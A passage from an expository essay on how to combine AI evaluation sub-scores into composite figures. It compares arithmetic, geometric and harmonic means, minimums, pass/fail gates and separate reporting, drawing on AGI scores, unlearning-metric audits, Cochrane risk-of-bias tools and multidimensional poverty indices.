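GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, and so is a harmonic mean in the limit, which would leave nothing to plot on half of the range. Fourati therefore replaces any score below 0.000001 with that number, and describes this floor as a minimal competence threshold or the noise level of the measurement. The floor doesn't change the other nine domain scores, but it has a large effect on the result.

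On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's other nine scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is 0.009072. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that product times the floor. With a floor of 0.000001 it is 0.157, which matches the published 16%. With a floor of 0.01 it is 0.394. Repeating the calculation for the other means gives:

| Floor | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over *p* |
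|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 58% | 16% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 58% | 31% | 1% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 39% | 9% | 36% |

GPT-5's domain scores are the same in every row, but because one of the ten is zero, each tenfold increase in the floor raises its geometric mean by about 26%. The floor affects GPT-4's mean more because GPT-4 has four zeros. As a result, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 68 times GPT-4's with the smallest floor and about 4 times with the largest.

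A floor of one millionth is hard to defend as a noise level. Hendrycks and colleagues score each domain in whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to separate a true zero from a few hundredths. A floor of 0.01 is arguably closer to what the tests can detect, and it would raise the headline figure by half, from 24% to 36%. An evaluator who wants to keep the measure could publish the range of results from several floors.

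Fourati offers some outside support for 24%, noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and a composite score have no common unit, and the match gets worse with a larger floor.

The floor also affects a thought experiment in the paper, in which a future model's memory storage score rises from 0 to 30% and nothing else changes. Its geometric mean would jump from 16% to 55%, while its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points. Fourati takes such jumps as a sign that closing one critical gap can transform a system, but about 60% of this jump comes from raising the storage score from the floor of one millionth to one hundredth, a difference in ability that no one could observe.

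The measure behaves better when no sub-score is close to zero. Fourati also applies it to 17 benchmarks on which Google had compared models in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's lowest result was 23.4%, and its average over *p* is 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72%. But very low scores can make the harmonic mean unstable even when none of them is zero. GPT-5.1 had an arithmetic mean of 58.2% but scored only 1.0% on MathArena Apex, a set of hard contest problems, and its harmonic mean works out at 10.8%. If it had matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1.6% on those problems, its harmonic mean would have been 14.2%. A difference of 0.6 points on one benchmark would have raised the harmonic mean by more than 3 points and the arithmetic mean by 0.04.

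### Grouping sets the weights

Evaluators often take means of means, and the grouping then gives the checks weights that the evaluators may not report. If the same power mean applies at both levels, each check's weight is 1 divided by the product of the number of groups and the number of checks in its group. For example, faithfulness has half the weight in Dorna and colleagues' audit formula only because they combine the two stability checks first.

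Exact Memorization and Paraphrased Probability tie at 0.782 only under this grouping. Their sub-scores from the audit by Lee and colleagues give different totals under others:

| Grouping | Weights for faithfulness, quantization and relearning | Exact Memorization | Paraphrased Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability checks combined first | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| All three together | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.771 | 0.811 |
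| Faithfulness and quantization combined first | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.721 | 0.831 |

The arithmetic mean has the same problem. A flat average puts Paraphrased Probability ahead, but nesting the average as Dorna and colleagues do would put Exact Memorization ahead, by 0.806 to 0.792. A reasonable argument for nesting is that faithfulness and robustness are different qualities, and robustness shouldn't count double merely because researchers devised two tests for it. That argument supports weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but readers can assess it only if the paper states those weights.

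Grouping also determines which scores can offset each other. Fourati's main calculation applies the stricter means between domains but keeps the original weighted sum inside each one. GPT-5's strong results for deduction and planning therefore offset its zero for adapting to unstated rules, and it scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning. Fourati's appendix applies the geometric mean inside the domains as well, and the reasoning score drops to 19% with the original weights and about 5% with equal ones. Fourati concludes that even 24% is probably too generous. These lower reasoning scores also depend on the floor, and would be 48% and 35% with a floor of 0.01.

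Deeper nesting gives each check less weight. Lee and colleagues propose adding their Unlearning Depth Score to the privacy part of the formula that ranks unlearning methods. They combine it with a summary of four membership inference tests, which check whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data. Privacy is one of three parts, alongside forgetting and usefulness, so the new score gets a sixth of the total weight and each of the four tests gets a twenty-fourth. The Unlearning Depth Score would have had a quarter of the weight if it had been added as a fourth part.

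## The case for the minimum and for pass/fail gates

Evaluators who let the lowest sub-score decide need no weights, exponents or floors. Their composite score is

C = min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub>),

which allows no compensation at all. Grouping stops mattering as well, because the minimum of several minimums is still the lowest number on the list. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, Paraphrased Probability would get 0.707 and Exact Memorization 0.605 however the auditor grouped the three checks.

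Gilda and Gilda illustrate the case with an invented language model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The arithmetic mean is 0.79, which suggests a competent system even though the model is poor at factuality. The geometric mean (0.75) and harmonic mean (0.70) are only modestly lower, while the minimum is 0.41. Gilda and Gilda call it *trust inflation* whenever overall confidence exceeds the reliability of the weakest evidence behind it.

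### Why the weakest condition sets a limit

The argument begins with the conclusion that someone wants to draw from the scores, for example that a model is fit to answer patients' questions. That conclusion depends on several conditions. The answers have to be true, patients have to understand them, and the model has to respond to what they asked. Suppose each condition is necessary, so that the conclusion fails if any one of them fails. Then all the conditions hold whenever the conclusion does, and the conclusion can't be more probable than the least probable condition:

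P(conclusion) ≤ min(P(A<sub>1</sub>), P(A<sub>2</sub>), …, P(A<sub>n</sub>)).

If there is a 41% chance that a model's answers are true often enough, there is at most a 41% chance that the model is fit for patients, however fluent it is.

Crooks, Kane and Cohen developed a similar account for educational tests in the 1990s. They treat the interpretation of a test score as a chain of inferences, each with an assumption that needs support. An examiner might move from a student's answers to a score, then to how the student would do on similar questions, and then to the student's ability outside the test. If the marking is wrong, adding more questions won't make the last inference sound. They advise validators to direct most of their attention to the weakest link, which is a more modest recommendation than reporting the weakest link as the score.

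*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This is not an endorsement of the minimum, because in the same passage NIST explains that trade-offs are usually involved and that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting, and it asks organizations to balance them. Its approach is closer to a set of gates, since it treats one characteristic, being valid and reliable, as a necessary condition for the rest and leaves the threshold for each measure to human judgment. NIST is currently revising the framework.

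The inequality holds for probabilities, but most sub-scores aren't probabilities. A factuality score of 0.41 might mean that the model answered 41% of factual questions correctly, which is different from a 41% chance that the model is factual enough for a given job. Accuracy of 41% could be plenty for suggesting story ideas, but even 95% could be far too low for drug doses.

The inequality does apply directly when the sub-scores are pass rates on the same set of cases. The *joint pass rate*, the share of cases that pass every check, can't exceed the lowest pass rate, but it can be much lower. In the example, the four failure rates add up to 0.84, so if no case failed more than one check, only 0.16 of the cases would pass them all. The joint pass rate could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.41, so the lowest pass rate is the most optimistic estimate of it.

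### Serial and parallel criteria

The argument depends on the checks being necessary, so its supporters need a way to tell which ones are. Gilda and Gilda call criteria *serial* if failure on one undermines the meaning of another. Factuality and coherence are serial because being coherent doesn't make a false answer true. So are safety and helpfulness, because helpful advice on committing a crime is still unsafe. Criteria are *parallel* if they concern separate aspects that fail independently, such as a model's English and its Spanish. Gilda and Gilda recommend the minimum as the default for serial criteria, but for parallel ones they prefer a probabilistic combination that gives credit for redundant evidence.

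The dependence between serial criteria often runs in one direction. For example, coherence adds little to a false answer, but a true answer with clumsy transitions keeps most of its value. The minimum treats these two failures alike. A gate on factuality fits this dependence better because it applies specifically to the check on which the others depend.

In engineering, a parallel system works as long as one of its components works. If two independent backup pumps each work 80% of the time, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. A model's English and Spanish may fail independently, but they aren't backups for each other, because someone who speaks only Spanish gains nothing from the model's English. To justify the pump formula, an evaluator has to show that one success is enough, not just that the failures are independent.

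Mixing up the two kinds of criteria can also penalize extra evidence. Gilda and Gilda propose a ceiling on how much confidence each type of evidence can justify: 0.70 for a language model acting as judge, 0.85 for an automatic metric, 0.95 for a controlled human study and 1.00 for a mathematical proof. Under the minimum, they write, a benchmark suite that combines a language-model judge with a controlled human study has a ceiling of 0.70. A team with a good human study would therefore lower its ceiling from 0.95 to 0.70 by adding a language-model judge, even if the judge agreed with the humans throughout. If both are evidence for the same claim, they are closer to substitutes than to separate requirements.

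### Between the minimum and the mean

An obvious objection is that a model could excel on nine checks out of ten and still get the score of its worst one. Gilda and Gilda reply that the minimum is only one end of a range. They use the *ordered weighted average*, which attaches weights to ranks instead of to particular checks. The evaluator sorts the sub-scores from highest, *s*<sub>(1)</sub>, to lowest, *s*<sub>(n)</sub>, and computes

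OWA = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>(1)</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>(2)</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*s*<sub>(n)</sub>,

with weights that sum to 1. Putting all the weight on the last rank gives the minimum, putting it all on the first gives the maximum, and equal weights give the arithmetic mean. A pessimism parameter summarizes the weights:

ρ = 1 − (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ<sub>i</sub> (*n* − *i*)*w*<sub>i</sub>.

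The value of ρ is 0 for the maximum, 0.5 for the mean and 1 for the minimum. Gilda and Gilda ask evaluators to declare their ρ. They defend a ρ of 1 for safety-critical uses, arguing that overestimating an evaluation's reliability does more harm there than underestimating it.

But with more than two checks, different rules can have the same ρ. In their example, three sets of weights all have a ρ of 0.5 but give different scores: equal weights give 0.79, splitting the weight between the highest and lowest sub-scores gives 0.68, and splitting it between the middle two gives 0.90. Evaluators who want to be transparent therefore have to publish the weights, not just ρ.

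The average of the *k* lowest sub-scores is an ordered weighted average that is easy to explain. With *k* = 1 it is the minimum, and with *k* = *n* it is the mean. In the example, the lowest two sub-scores average 0.645. Averaging two still emphasizes weak results, but a single check no longer determines the whole score.

### Products

Multiplying the sub-scores is stricter than taking the minimum. Three independent checks that each pass 90% of cases have a joint pass rate of 0.9³ = 0.729. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies this reasoning to benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over several steps. The validity of a score depends on three layers: whether the tasks represent the intended ability, whether simulated users behave like real ones, and whether the grader is right. Caban's limit on overall validity is

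V<sub>total</sub> ≤ V<sub>1</sub> × V<sub>2</sub> × V<sub>3</sub>.

If the layers lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42 of it remains. Caban presents this limit as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it needs caution because it assumes that the layers fail independently. If the same cases went wrong at every layer, 0.70 of the signal could survive, which is the minimum of the three retained fractions, while only 0.25 would survive if the failures never overlapped. Caban argues that the limit is too optimistic when one company's models are used in several layers, since shared biases can make each layer look better than it is. That may well be true, but the error would then be in the three estimates, and multiplying them can't correct it.

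Caban could not assign a value to the third layer for any of the five benchmark configurations examined. A limit based on necessary conditions can handle a missing value better than an average. If two layers have values of 0.7 and 0.8, the minimum caps the total at 0.7 whatever the third value is, while an average of the two known layers sets no such cap.

The main weakness of products is that they depend on the number of checks. Ten checks at 0.9 give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Splitting one check into two near-copies lowers the product but does not change the minimum. Gilda and Gilda argue for the minimum on this basis, using a result about *t-norms*, which are rules for combining degrees of truth with "and". The minimum is the only continuous t-norm for which counting the same evidence twice changes nothing. They also describe it as the conservative end of the family, but it is the most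 lenient t-norm, because every other one, including the product, gives results equal to or below it. It is strict when compared with averages, which never fall below it.

### Gates

A *gate* is a threshold on one check that a system must meet whatever its other sub-scores are. An evaluator can gate only some of the checks, then use any rule to score the systems that pass. The table applies five rules to the example by Gilda and Gilda and to two variations on it.

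| Rule | Original sub-scores | Coherence falls to 0.60 | Factuality rises to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.315 | 0.215 | 0.461 |
| Minimum | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.600 |
| Average of the lowest two | 0.645 | 0.505 | 0.740 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.790 | 0.720 | 0.838 |
| Gate of 0.60 on factuality, then the mean | fail | fail | 0.838 |

The large fall in coherence doesn't change the minimum, because factuality is still lower. With the gate, a small difference in factuality can decide the result, since a score of 0.59 would fail and 0.60 gets a combined score of 0.838.

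Gates are also useful when the checks have different zero points. In the unlearning audit, the minimum would give the constant metric 0.5, its chance-level score for faithfulness, compared with 0.234 for Truth Ratio. A gate of 0.6 on faithfulness would exclude the constant metric but keep Truth Ratio and even CKA, the weakest of the five metrics compared earlier.

### Quality scales in medicine

Medical researchers have had this dispute for decades over how to judge clinical trials. A trial can mislead because the staff enrolling patients know which treatment comes next and steer people accordingly, because the person assessing the outcome knows who got which drug, or because patients drop out. Reviewers used to rate trials on quality scales, adding up points for avoiding such problems. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) describes a 1995 survey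 that found 25 scales and nine checklists, with between three and 57 items each. Many included items unrelated to bias, such as whether the researchers had calculated the sample size they needed. Scales also often gave points for reporting a procedure, whether or not the researchers had carried it out properly.

In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues tested how much the choice of quality scale matters. They took 17 trials comparing low-molecular-weight heparin with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery, and used each of 25 scales to divide them into high-quality and low-quality trials. For each division they pooled the results and calculated the relative risk of deep vein thrombosis, where a figure below 1 favors low-molecular-weight heparin.

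With six of the scales, only the low-quality trials showed a significant advantage for the newer drug. With seven others, only the high-quality trials did. The remaining 12 gave similar estimates for both groups. The relative risk in high-quality trials ranged from 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90) to 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21), depending on the scale. A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have found a significant advantage for the newer drug with one scale and none with another.

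Jüni's team also found no significant association between the size of the drug's effect and the summary scores, or between the effect and two of three individual features, concealing the next allocation and handling withdrawals well. The third feature was whether the assessors knew who had received which drug. Trials in which they knew exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 57%, so this single result is fragile, but it shows how adding checks together can hide an informative one among uninformative ones.

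A scale can also leave out an important check. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) examined the instructions of 50 groups within Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. Forty-one recommended judging components separately, and all 41 included concealment of allocation. Nine recommended a scale, and only two of those nine recommended assessing concealment.

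Cochrane had already begun to replace this mixture of tools. A group of 16 statisticians, epidemiologists and review authors met in May 2005 to design a common one, which Cochrane adopted in February 2008. Its first principle, as listed in Higgins (2011), is "Do not use quality scales". Reviewers rate each source of bias separately and then decide which ones matter most for their question. For example, blinding patients is critical if the outcome is pain, because patients report it themselves.

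The revised tool, introduced in *RoB 2*, moves closer to the minimum. Reviewers judge five domains: randomization, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting. Each gets a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) requires the overall risk to be at least as severe as the risk in the worst domain. It can be more severe, since several domains with "some concerns" may add up to a high risk overall. Reviewers can also override the proposed ratings if they justify it in writing. They may not add domains, and as a side effect, the rating can't get worse just because someone ran more checks.

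This history is strong evidence against adding up points with weights nobody can defend, but much weaker evidence for the minimum. Jüni's team didn't test a worst-domain rule, and under such a rule, two features with no detectable effect in their data could have determined a trial's rating. The importance of a flaw can also depend on the result. Higgins and Altman (2008), in *Summary assessments of the risk of bias*, point out that poor concealment might substantially reduce confidence in a small effect, while minor problems with missing data might matter little if the effect is large. A fixed minimum can't adjust for that, which may be why Cochrane allows overrides.

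### Noise and unused information

The minimum gives developers a reason to work on the weakest check. But it would rank a model with 0.42 on all four of Gilda and Gilda's checks above their original model, whose lowest score is 0.41, even though the original is far better at reasoning, fluency and coherence. An evaluator can compare the second-lowest sub-scores to break exact ties, but these two models aren't tied.

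A gap of 0.01 could easily be chance, and the minimum is unusually sensitive to chance. Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 0.9 on each of ten checks, and an evaluator tests each check on 100 items. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. If the errors are independent, the mean of the ten rates has a standard error of about 0.01 and is right on average. The lowest of the ten is usually low by chance, and its expected value is about 0.85. With 40 checks it would be 0.83. Minimums therefore don't give a fair comparison between systems tested on different numbers of checks. More data reduces the bias. With ten checks and 1,000 items per check, the expected minimum is 0.885.

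Gates have the same problem. If the evaluator requires at least 0.85 on every check, the system fails any given check about 4% of the time, but it fails at least one of the ten about a third of the time. If the gates were set at 0.90, the system's true pass rate, it would pass all ten less than 1% of the time.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a high average can hide failures that a parent would want to know about. Its benchmark scores responses to teenagers from −2 to +2, and a negative score means that the response made a danger worse. InternLM2.5-20B had the highest average of 13 models on single messages, yet it scored below zero on 12 of the 15 items about meeting strangers or online contacts in person. With only 15 items, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is wide, from about 55% to 93%. But every model failed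 at least nine of these items, so bad luck for one model is an unlikely explanation.

The benchmark also has 100 longer conversations, one for each combination of ten risk areas and ten ways danger builds up over a conversation. Because each combination has only one conversation, the minimum across combinations would depend on a single score. Even GLM-4-32B, the best model on this part, would get a failing minimum, since it scored below zero on six of the ten conversations that involved pressure from a relationship. A human checked 150 of the scores and disagreed with the automatic judge on 40. The judge had been harsher in 38 of those, so a minimum will tend to pick out the judge's harshest mistakes.

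Confidence intervals are one remedy. A result of 85 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.91, so it is compatible with a true rate of 0.90. A lenient evaluator could fail a system only if the whole interval lies below the gate. For dangerous uses, it makes more sense to pass a system only if the whole interval lies above the gate, which takes 96 correct answers out of 100 when the gate is 0.90. The intervals still need to be wider when there are many checks. Under the lenient policy, the system with a true rate of 0.90 on all ten checks would fail at least one gate of 0.90 about a third of the time with 95% intervals, and about 5% of the time with 99.5% intervals.

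Averaging the lowest few sub-scores also helps. For the same system, the expected average of the three lowest is about 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the minimum.

Another option is to gate only the few necessary checks and average the rest. In the Benchmark Health Index, the minimum would give AIME 2025 a score of 0.115, for its lack of headroom, and VitaBench 0.245, for its low adoption. Only the lack of headroom is a serious obstacle to using the benchmark next year. A gate of 0.20 on headroom alone would exclude AIME 2025 and GSM8K and leave VitaBench with its score of 0.494. The evaluator would still have to defend the threshold, because AIME 2025 would pass a gate of 0.10 and keep its old score of 0.495, just ahead of VitaBench.

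## The case for reporting every check separately

Whether a gate on headroom should exclude AIME 2025 depends on what someone wants the benchmark for. A laboratory testing next year's strongest models needs plenty of headroom, while a student comparing small models on a laptop may find AIME 2025 hard enough. Supporters of the profile think every aggregation rule has this problem, because its author answers in advance a question that only the user can answer. They would publish all the sub-scores and let readers weigh them.

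### Validity depends on the use

This position draws on theory from psychological testing. Samuel Messick, who shaped the modern concept of validity, described it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on a score. Michael Kane extended his chain of inferences, which also figures in the case for the minimum, to the intended use of the score and held that more ambitious uses need more evidence. The 2014 edition of the testing Standards, which Salaudeen and colleagues quote, likewise ties validity to the "proposed uses of tests", so on this view nobody can call a test valid without naming a use.

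In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring how well a model answers such problems. They want more explanation before anyone treats the same score as evidence of logical reasoning, partly because the problems also demand reading comprehension.

A single ranking can't serve two uses that call for opposite choices. One auditor of unlearned models has good reason to choose Exact Memorization and another to choose Paraphrased Probability, but any formula either ranks one metric higher, which misleads one of the auditors, or ties them, which helps neither. This is an argument only against using one formula for everybody, since each auditor could choose weights to suit the job. Defenders of separate reporting answer that auditors need the sub-scores to do that.

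Some evidence about validity also doesn't come as a number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, says that experts decide whether a benchmark covers the ability it is meant to test by reading the questions, not by computing a statistic. The chapter also describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with stable rankings and clean results on every internal consistency check. Its questions come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site, so the scores reflect memorized solutions. Neither a formula combining the internal checks nor a profile listing them separately would reveal the problem, because someone has to think of checking the training data.

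Validity theory doesn't fully support the profile either. Messick called validity a unitary concept and expected evaluators to reach an overall judgement, so by his standard a list of sub-scores with no conclusion would be incomplete. Denny Borsboom rejects the idea that validity depends on use. He holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Someone who accepts his definition can still agree that a valid test may suit one job and not another, and the profile's defenders need only that claim.

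### The dashboard argument

In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi advised the French president on how to measure economic and social progress. It argued against combining people's current well-being and its sustainability, meaning whether it can last, into one measure. The commission said that a driver needs to know both the car's speed and its remaining fuel, and that a gauge combining the two would be no help. A driver who saw only the combined figure wouldn't know whether to brake or refuel.

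The economist Martin Ravallion, in *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, applied similar reasoning to indices that combine health, schooling and living standards. He doubts that any single index can be a sufficient statistic for poverty, meaning one that keeps all the relevant information in the data. He also objects to the weights. Analysts can add up different goods at market prices, but when they add up deprivations, such as a lack of schooling and a lack of clean water, they usually set the weights themselves. Ravallion therefore wants a credible set of indices. He accepts that some partial aggregation is still necessary, ideally with weights that match the well-informed choices of poor people.

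His main target was a method by Sabina Alkire and James Foster, which the United Nations used for its Multidimensional Poverty Index. The index's ten indicators cover health, education and living standards, which each get a third of the weight. In *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, Alkire and Foster (2011) compare two regions that both score 0.39, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. In Madhya Pradesh, 51% of people were poor and lived with a nutritional deprivation, compared with 17% in the Congo. For lack of electricity, the corresponding figures were 25% and 69%. The two governments would have reason to spend their money differently, but they couldn't tell that from the overall score.

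Alkire and Foster present this breakdown as a strength of their index. Alkire also stressed, in her response to Ravallion, that the total has meaning in itself and that anyone can break it down into its parts (published in Green, 2010, *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index*). So both sides want the parts published but disagree about what the total adds.

### Profiles in AI evaluation

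*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) was an early call for detailed reporting of AI results. One of its examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. The system misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on who is in the test set. It would be 82% accurate on a set split equally between these two groups, and 96% accurate on a set with nine lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman.

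Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to report breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" aggregate scores, and to explain how they aggregated. BIG-bench's leaderboard, for example, averages more than 200 language tasks, which gives a task about sports as much influence as one about causal reasoning. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to label every test case with the features that might matter, and that dividing the data into small groups produces patterns by chance. They advise choosing the important features in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

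Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts, and found that about 61% targeted an ability with several parts. They recommend measuring each part separately, but accept combining several measures of the same concept when none of them is adequate alone.

The review's checklist for judging benchmarks has eight headings, including a clear definition of the ability, a representative set of questions, tests for contamination and an analysis of errors. It has no total score, like the tools that replaced quality scales for medical trials. A benchmark's creators answer each item and explain any they skip, so that users can decide whether the benchmark fits their needs. A total would treat all skipped items alike, although users can fix some omissions later and not others. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks came with uncertainty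 estimates or statistical tests, but a user who has the individual results can add those. If the creators chose questions because they were easy to obtain, as happened at least in part for 27% of the benchmarks, no later calculation can make the questions representative.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) keeps aggregate scores but makes them traceable. The system links each published result to a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a subset of its questions and a scoring rule. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can learn that this is its accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, as presented by the company Artificial Analysis. Separate signals cover whether others could reproduce the result, how complete its documentation is, who reported it, and whether it can be compared with other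 results.

The public record is often too incomplete for this to work well. Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. A profile assembled from such sources could look more exact than it is, and the separate sub-scores may also be too unreliable to report.

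### When a profile produces a ranking

Readers can rank two systems from their profiles alone if one *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every check and better on at least one. With sub-scores *x*<sub>j</sub> and *y*<sub>j</sub>, the first system dominates the second if

*x*<sub>j</sub> ≥ *y*<sub>j</sub> for every check *j*, and *x*<sub>j</sub> > *y*<sub>j</sub> for at least one.

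Separate scores can show that one system dominates another, meaning it scores at least as high on every check and higher on at least one, without any weights, exponents or thresholds. The averages, products and minimums can't reverse that order, although some can produce a tie. In the AGI scores by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it equals the older model in three domains and beats it in the other seven. The dispute over which mean to use is therefore only about how far ahead GPT-5 is.

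Dominance is rarer when systems have different strengths. The five unlearning metrics compared earlier form ten pairs, and only one pair has a dominant member:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under quantization | Stability under relearning | Dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | Paraphrased Probability |
| Exact Memorization | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | none |
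| Paraphrased Probability | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 | none |
| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | none |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | none |

Tiny differences decide some of these comparisons. The Unlearning Depth Score dominates Paraphrased Probability only because it is 0.001 ahead under relearning. Truth Ratio fails to dominate CKA only because it is 0.001 behind under quantization, although it is far ahead on the other two checks. A sensible reader would treat such gaps as ties. If gaps of up to 0.03 count as ties, one metric dominates the other in six of the ten pairs, and the Unlearning Depth Score dominates the other four metrics. That tolerance is a judgement too, but it is easier to defend than a full set of weights because the evaluator can base it on measurement error.

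Adding checks makes dominance less likely. If two systems were equally likely to be ahead on each of *n* independent checks, the probability that one dominates the other would be 2/2<sup>n</sup>, which is 25% for three checks and 0.2% for ten. Real sub-scores tend to rise together, so dominance is more common than that, but a complete ranking from a long profile will still usually require further judgements.

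Those judgements can be modest. Suppose an auditor uses a weighted sum that gives faithfulness and quantization equal weights. Exact Memorization then scores higher than Paraphrased Probability if relearning gets less than about 29% of the weight, and lower if it gets more, so the auditor only has to decide whether relearning should get more or less than that.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, ask researchers to write such a judgement down. Their template covers metrics for explainable AI (XAI), which aims to show why a model gave a particular output, and it has no total score. If two metrics conflict, the researcher has to state which property takes priority for the intended use, and why. For example, Deletion AUC removes the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and records how quickly the model's confidence falls, while Insertion AUC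 adds those parts back. If the two conflict, Gipiškis and Kurasova would give priority to Deletion AUC in a safety audit that has to identify which features the model can't work without.

### Failures on the same cases or on different ones

Alkire and Foster object that separate averages don't show whether the failures fall on the same cases, which is a problem even if readers know exactly what matters to them. If half of a model's answers pass only check A and the other half pass only check B, both sub-scores are 0.5, but the joint pass rate, the share of answers that pass both checks, is 0. If half of the answers pass both checks and the other half pass neither, the sub-scores are still 0.5, but the joint pass rate is also 0.5.

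A profile does set limits on the joint pass rate, as in Gilda and Gilda's example. For *n* pass rates,

max(0, *s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub> − (*n* − 1)) ≤ joint pass rate ≤ min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub>).

If two sub-scores are both 0.90, the share of cases that pass both checks is between 0.80 and 0.90, which may be precise enough. With five sub-scores of 0.90, the share that pass every check is between 0.50 and 0.90, and with ten it is between 0 and 0.90. A longer profile gives more detail about each check but can leave more uncertainty about how many cases are free of faults.

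Alkire and Foster's own illustration has four people and four kinds of deprivation. The same example works for four answers and four checks:

| Measure | One answer fails all four checks | Each answer fails a different check |
|---|---|---|
| Every sub-score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Joint pass rate | 0.75 | 0 |
| Share of answers that fail at least two checks | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alkire-Foster index (higher is worse) | 0.25 | 0 |

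Their index uses two cutoffs. The first determines whether a person is deprived on each indicator, and the second is the number of deprivations that makes a person poor, here two. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by poor people's average share of deprivations. In the first column, a quarter of the people are poor and they have every deprivation, so the index is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. In the second column, nobody has more than one deprivation, so nobody is poor.

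The joint pass rate and the index rank the two columns in opposite order. Alkire and Foster care most about people with several deprivations at once, so they prefer the second column. Someone who can publish only flawless answers should prefer the first, where three of the four answers are usable. The overlap therefore matters, but whether overlapping failures are better or worse depends on the use, and supporters of the profile start from this point.

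The joint pass rate can also be too strict to be informative. Alkire and Foster cite a study of India with ten indicators in which 97% of people had at least one deprivation, so only 3% passed every check. Just 0.1% failed all ten. They therefore put the cutoff between these extremes, which means they have to justify where they put it.

### Combining before or after averaging

The objection applies equally to most composite scores. Alkire, Foster and colleagues (2015) point out that dashboards and composite indices both fail to show overlap when they start from separate averages. In the example with two checks, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of 0.5 and 0.5 are all 0.5, and so is the minimum, whether or not any answer passes both. No formula can recover the overlap after an evaluator has averaged each check over the cases.

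The alternative is to combine the checks for each case first and then average over the cases, as Wu and colleagues do with steered answers. With the arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference because the same numbers are added either way, so the result doesn't depend on whether the same cases score well on every check. With the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum, combining first gives a result that is equal or lower. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for clarity, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. Each check averages 0.6, so the harmonic mean and the minimum of the two averages are also 0.6. Combining first gives each answer a harmonic mean of 0.45 or a minimum of 0.3, and averaging over the two answers leaves those values unchanged.

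If every check is pass or fail, these stricter rules all give a case 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it fails any, so each rule yields the joint pass rate. The choice of exponent matters for pass/fail checks only when evaluators average each check across cases before combining the checks.

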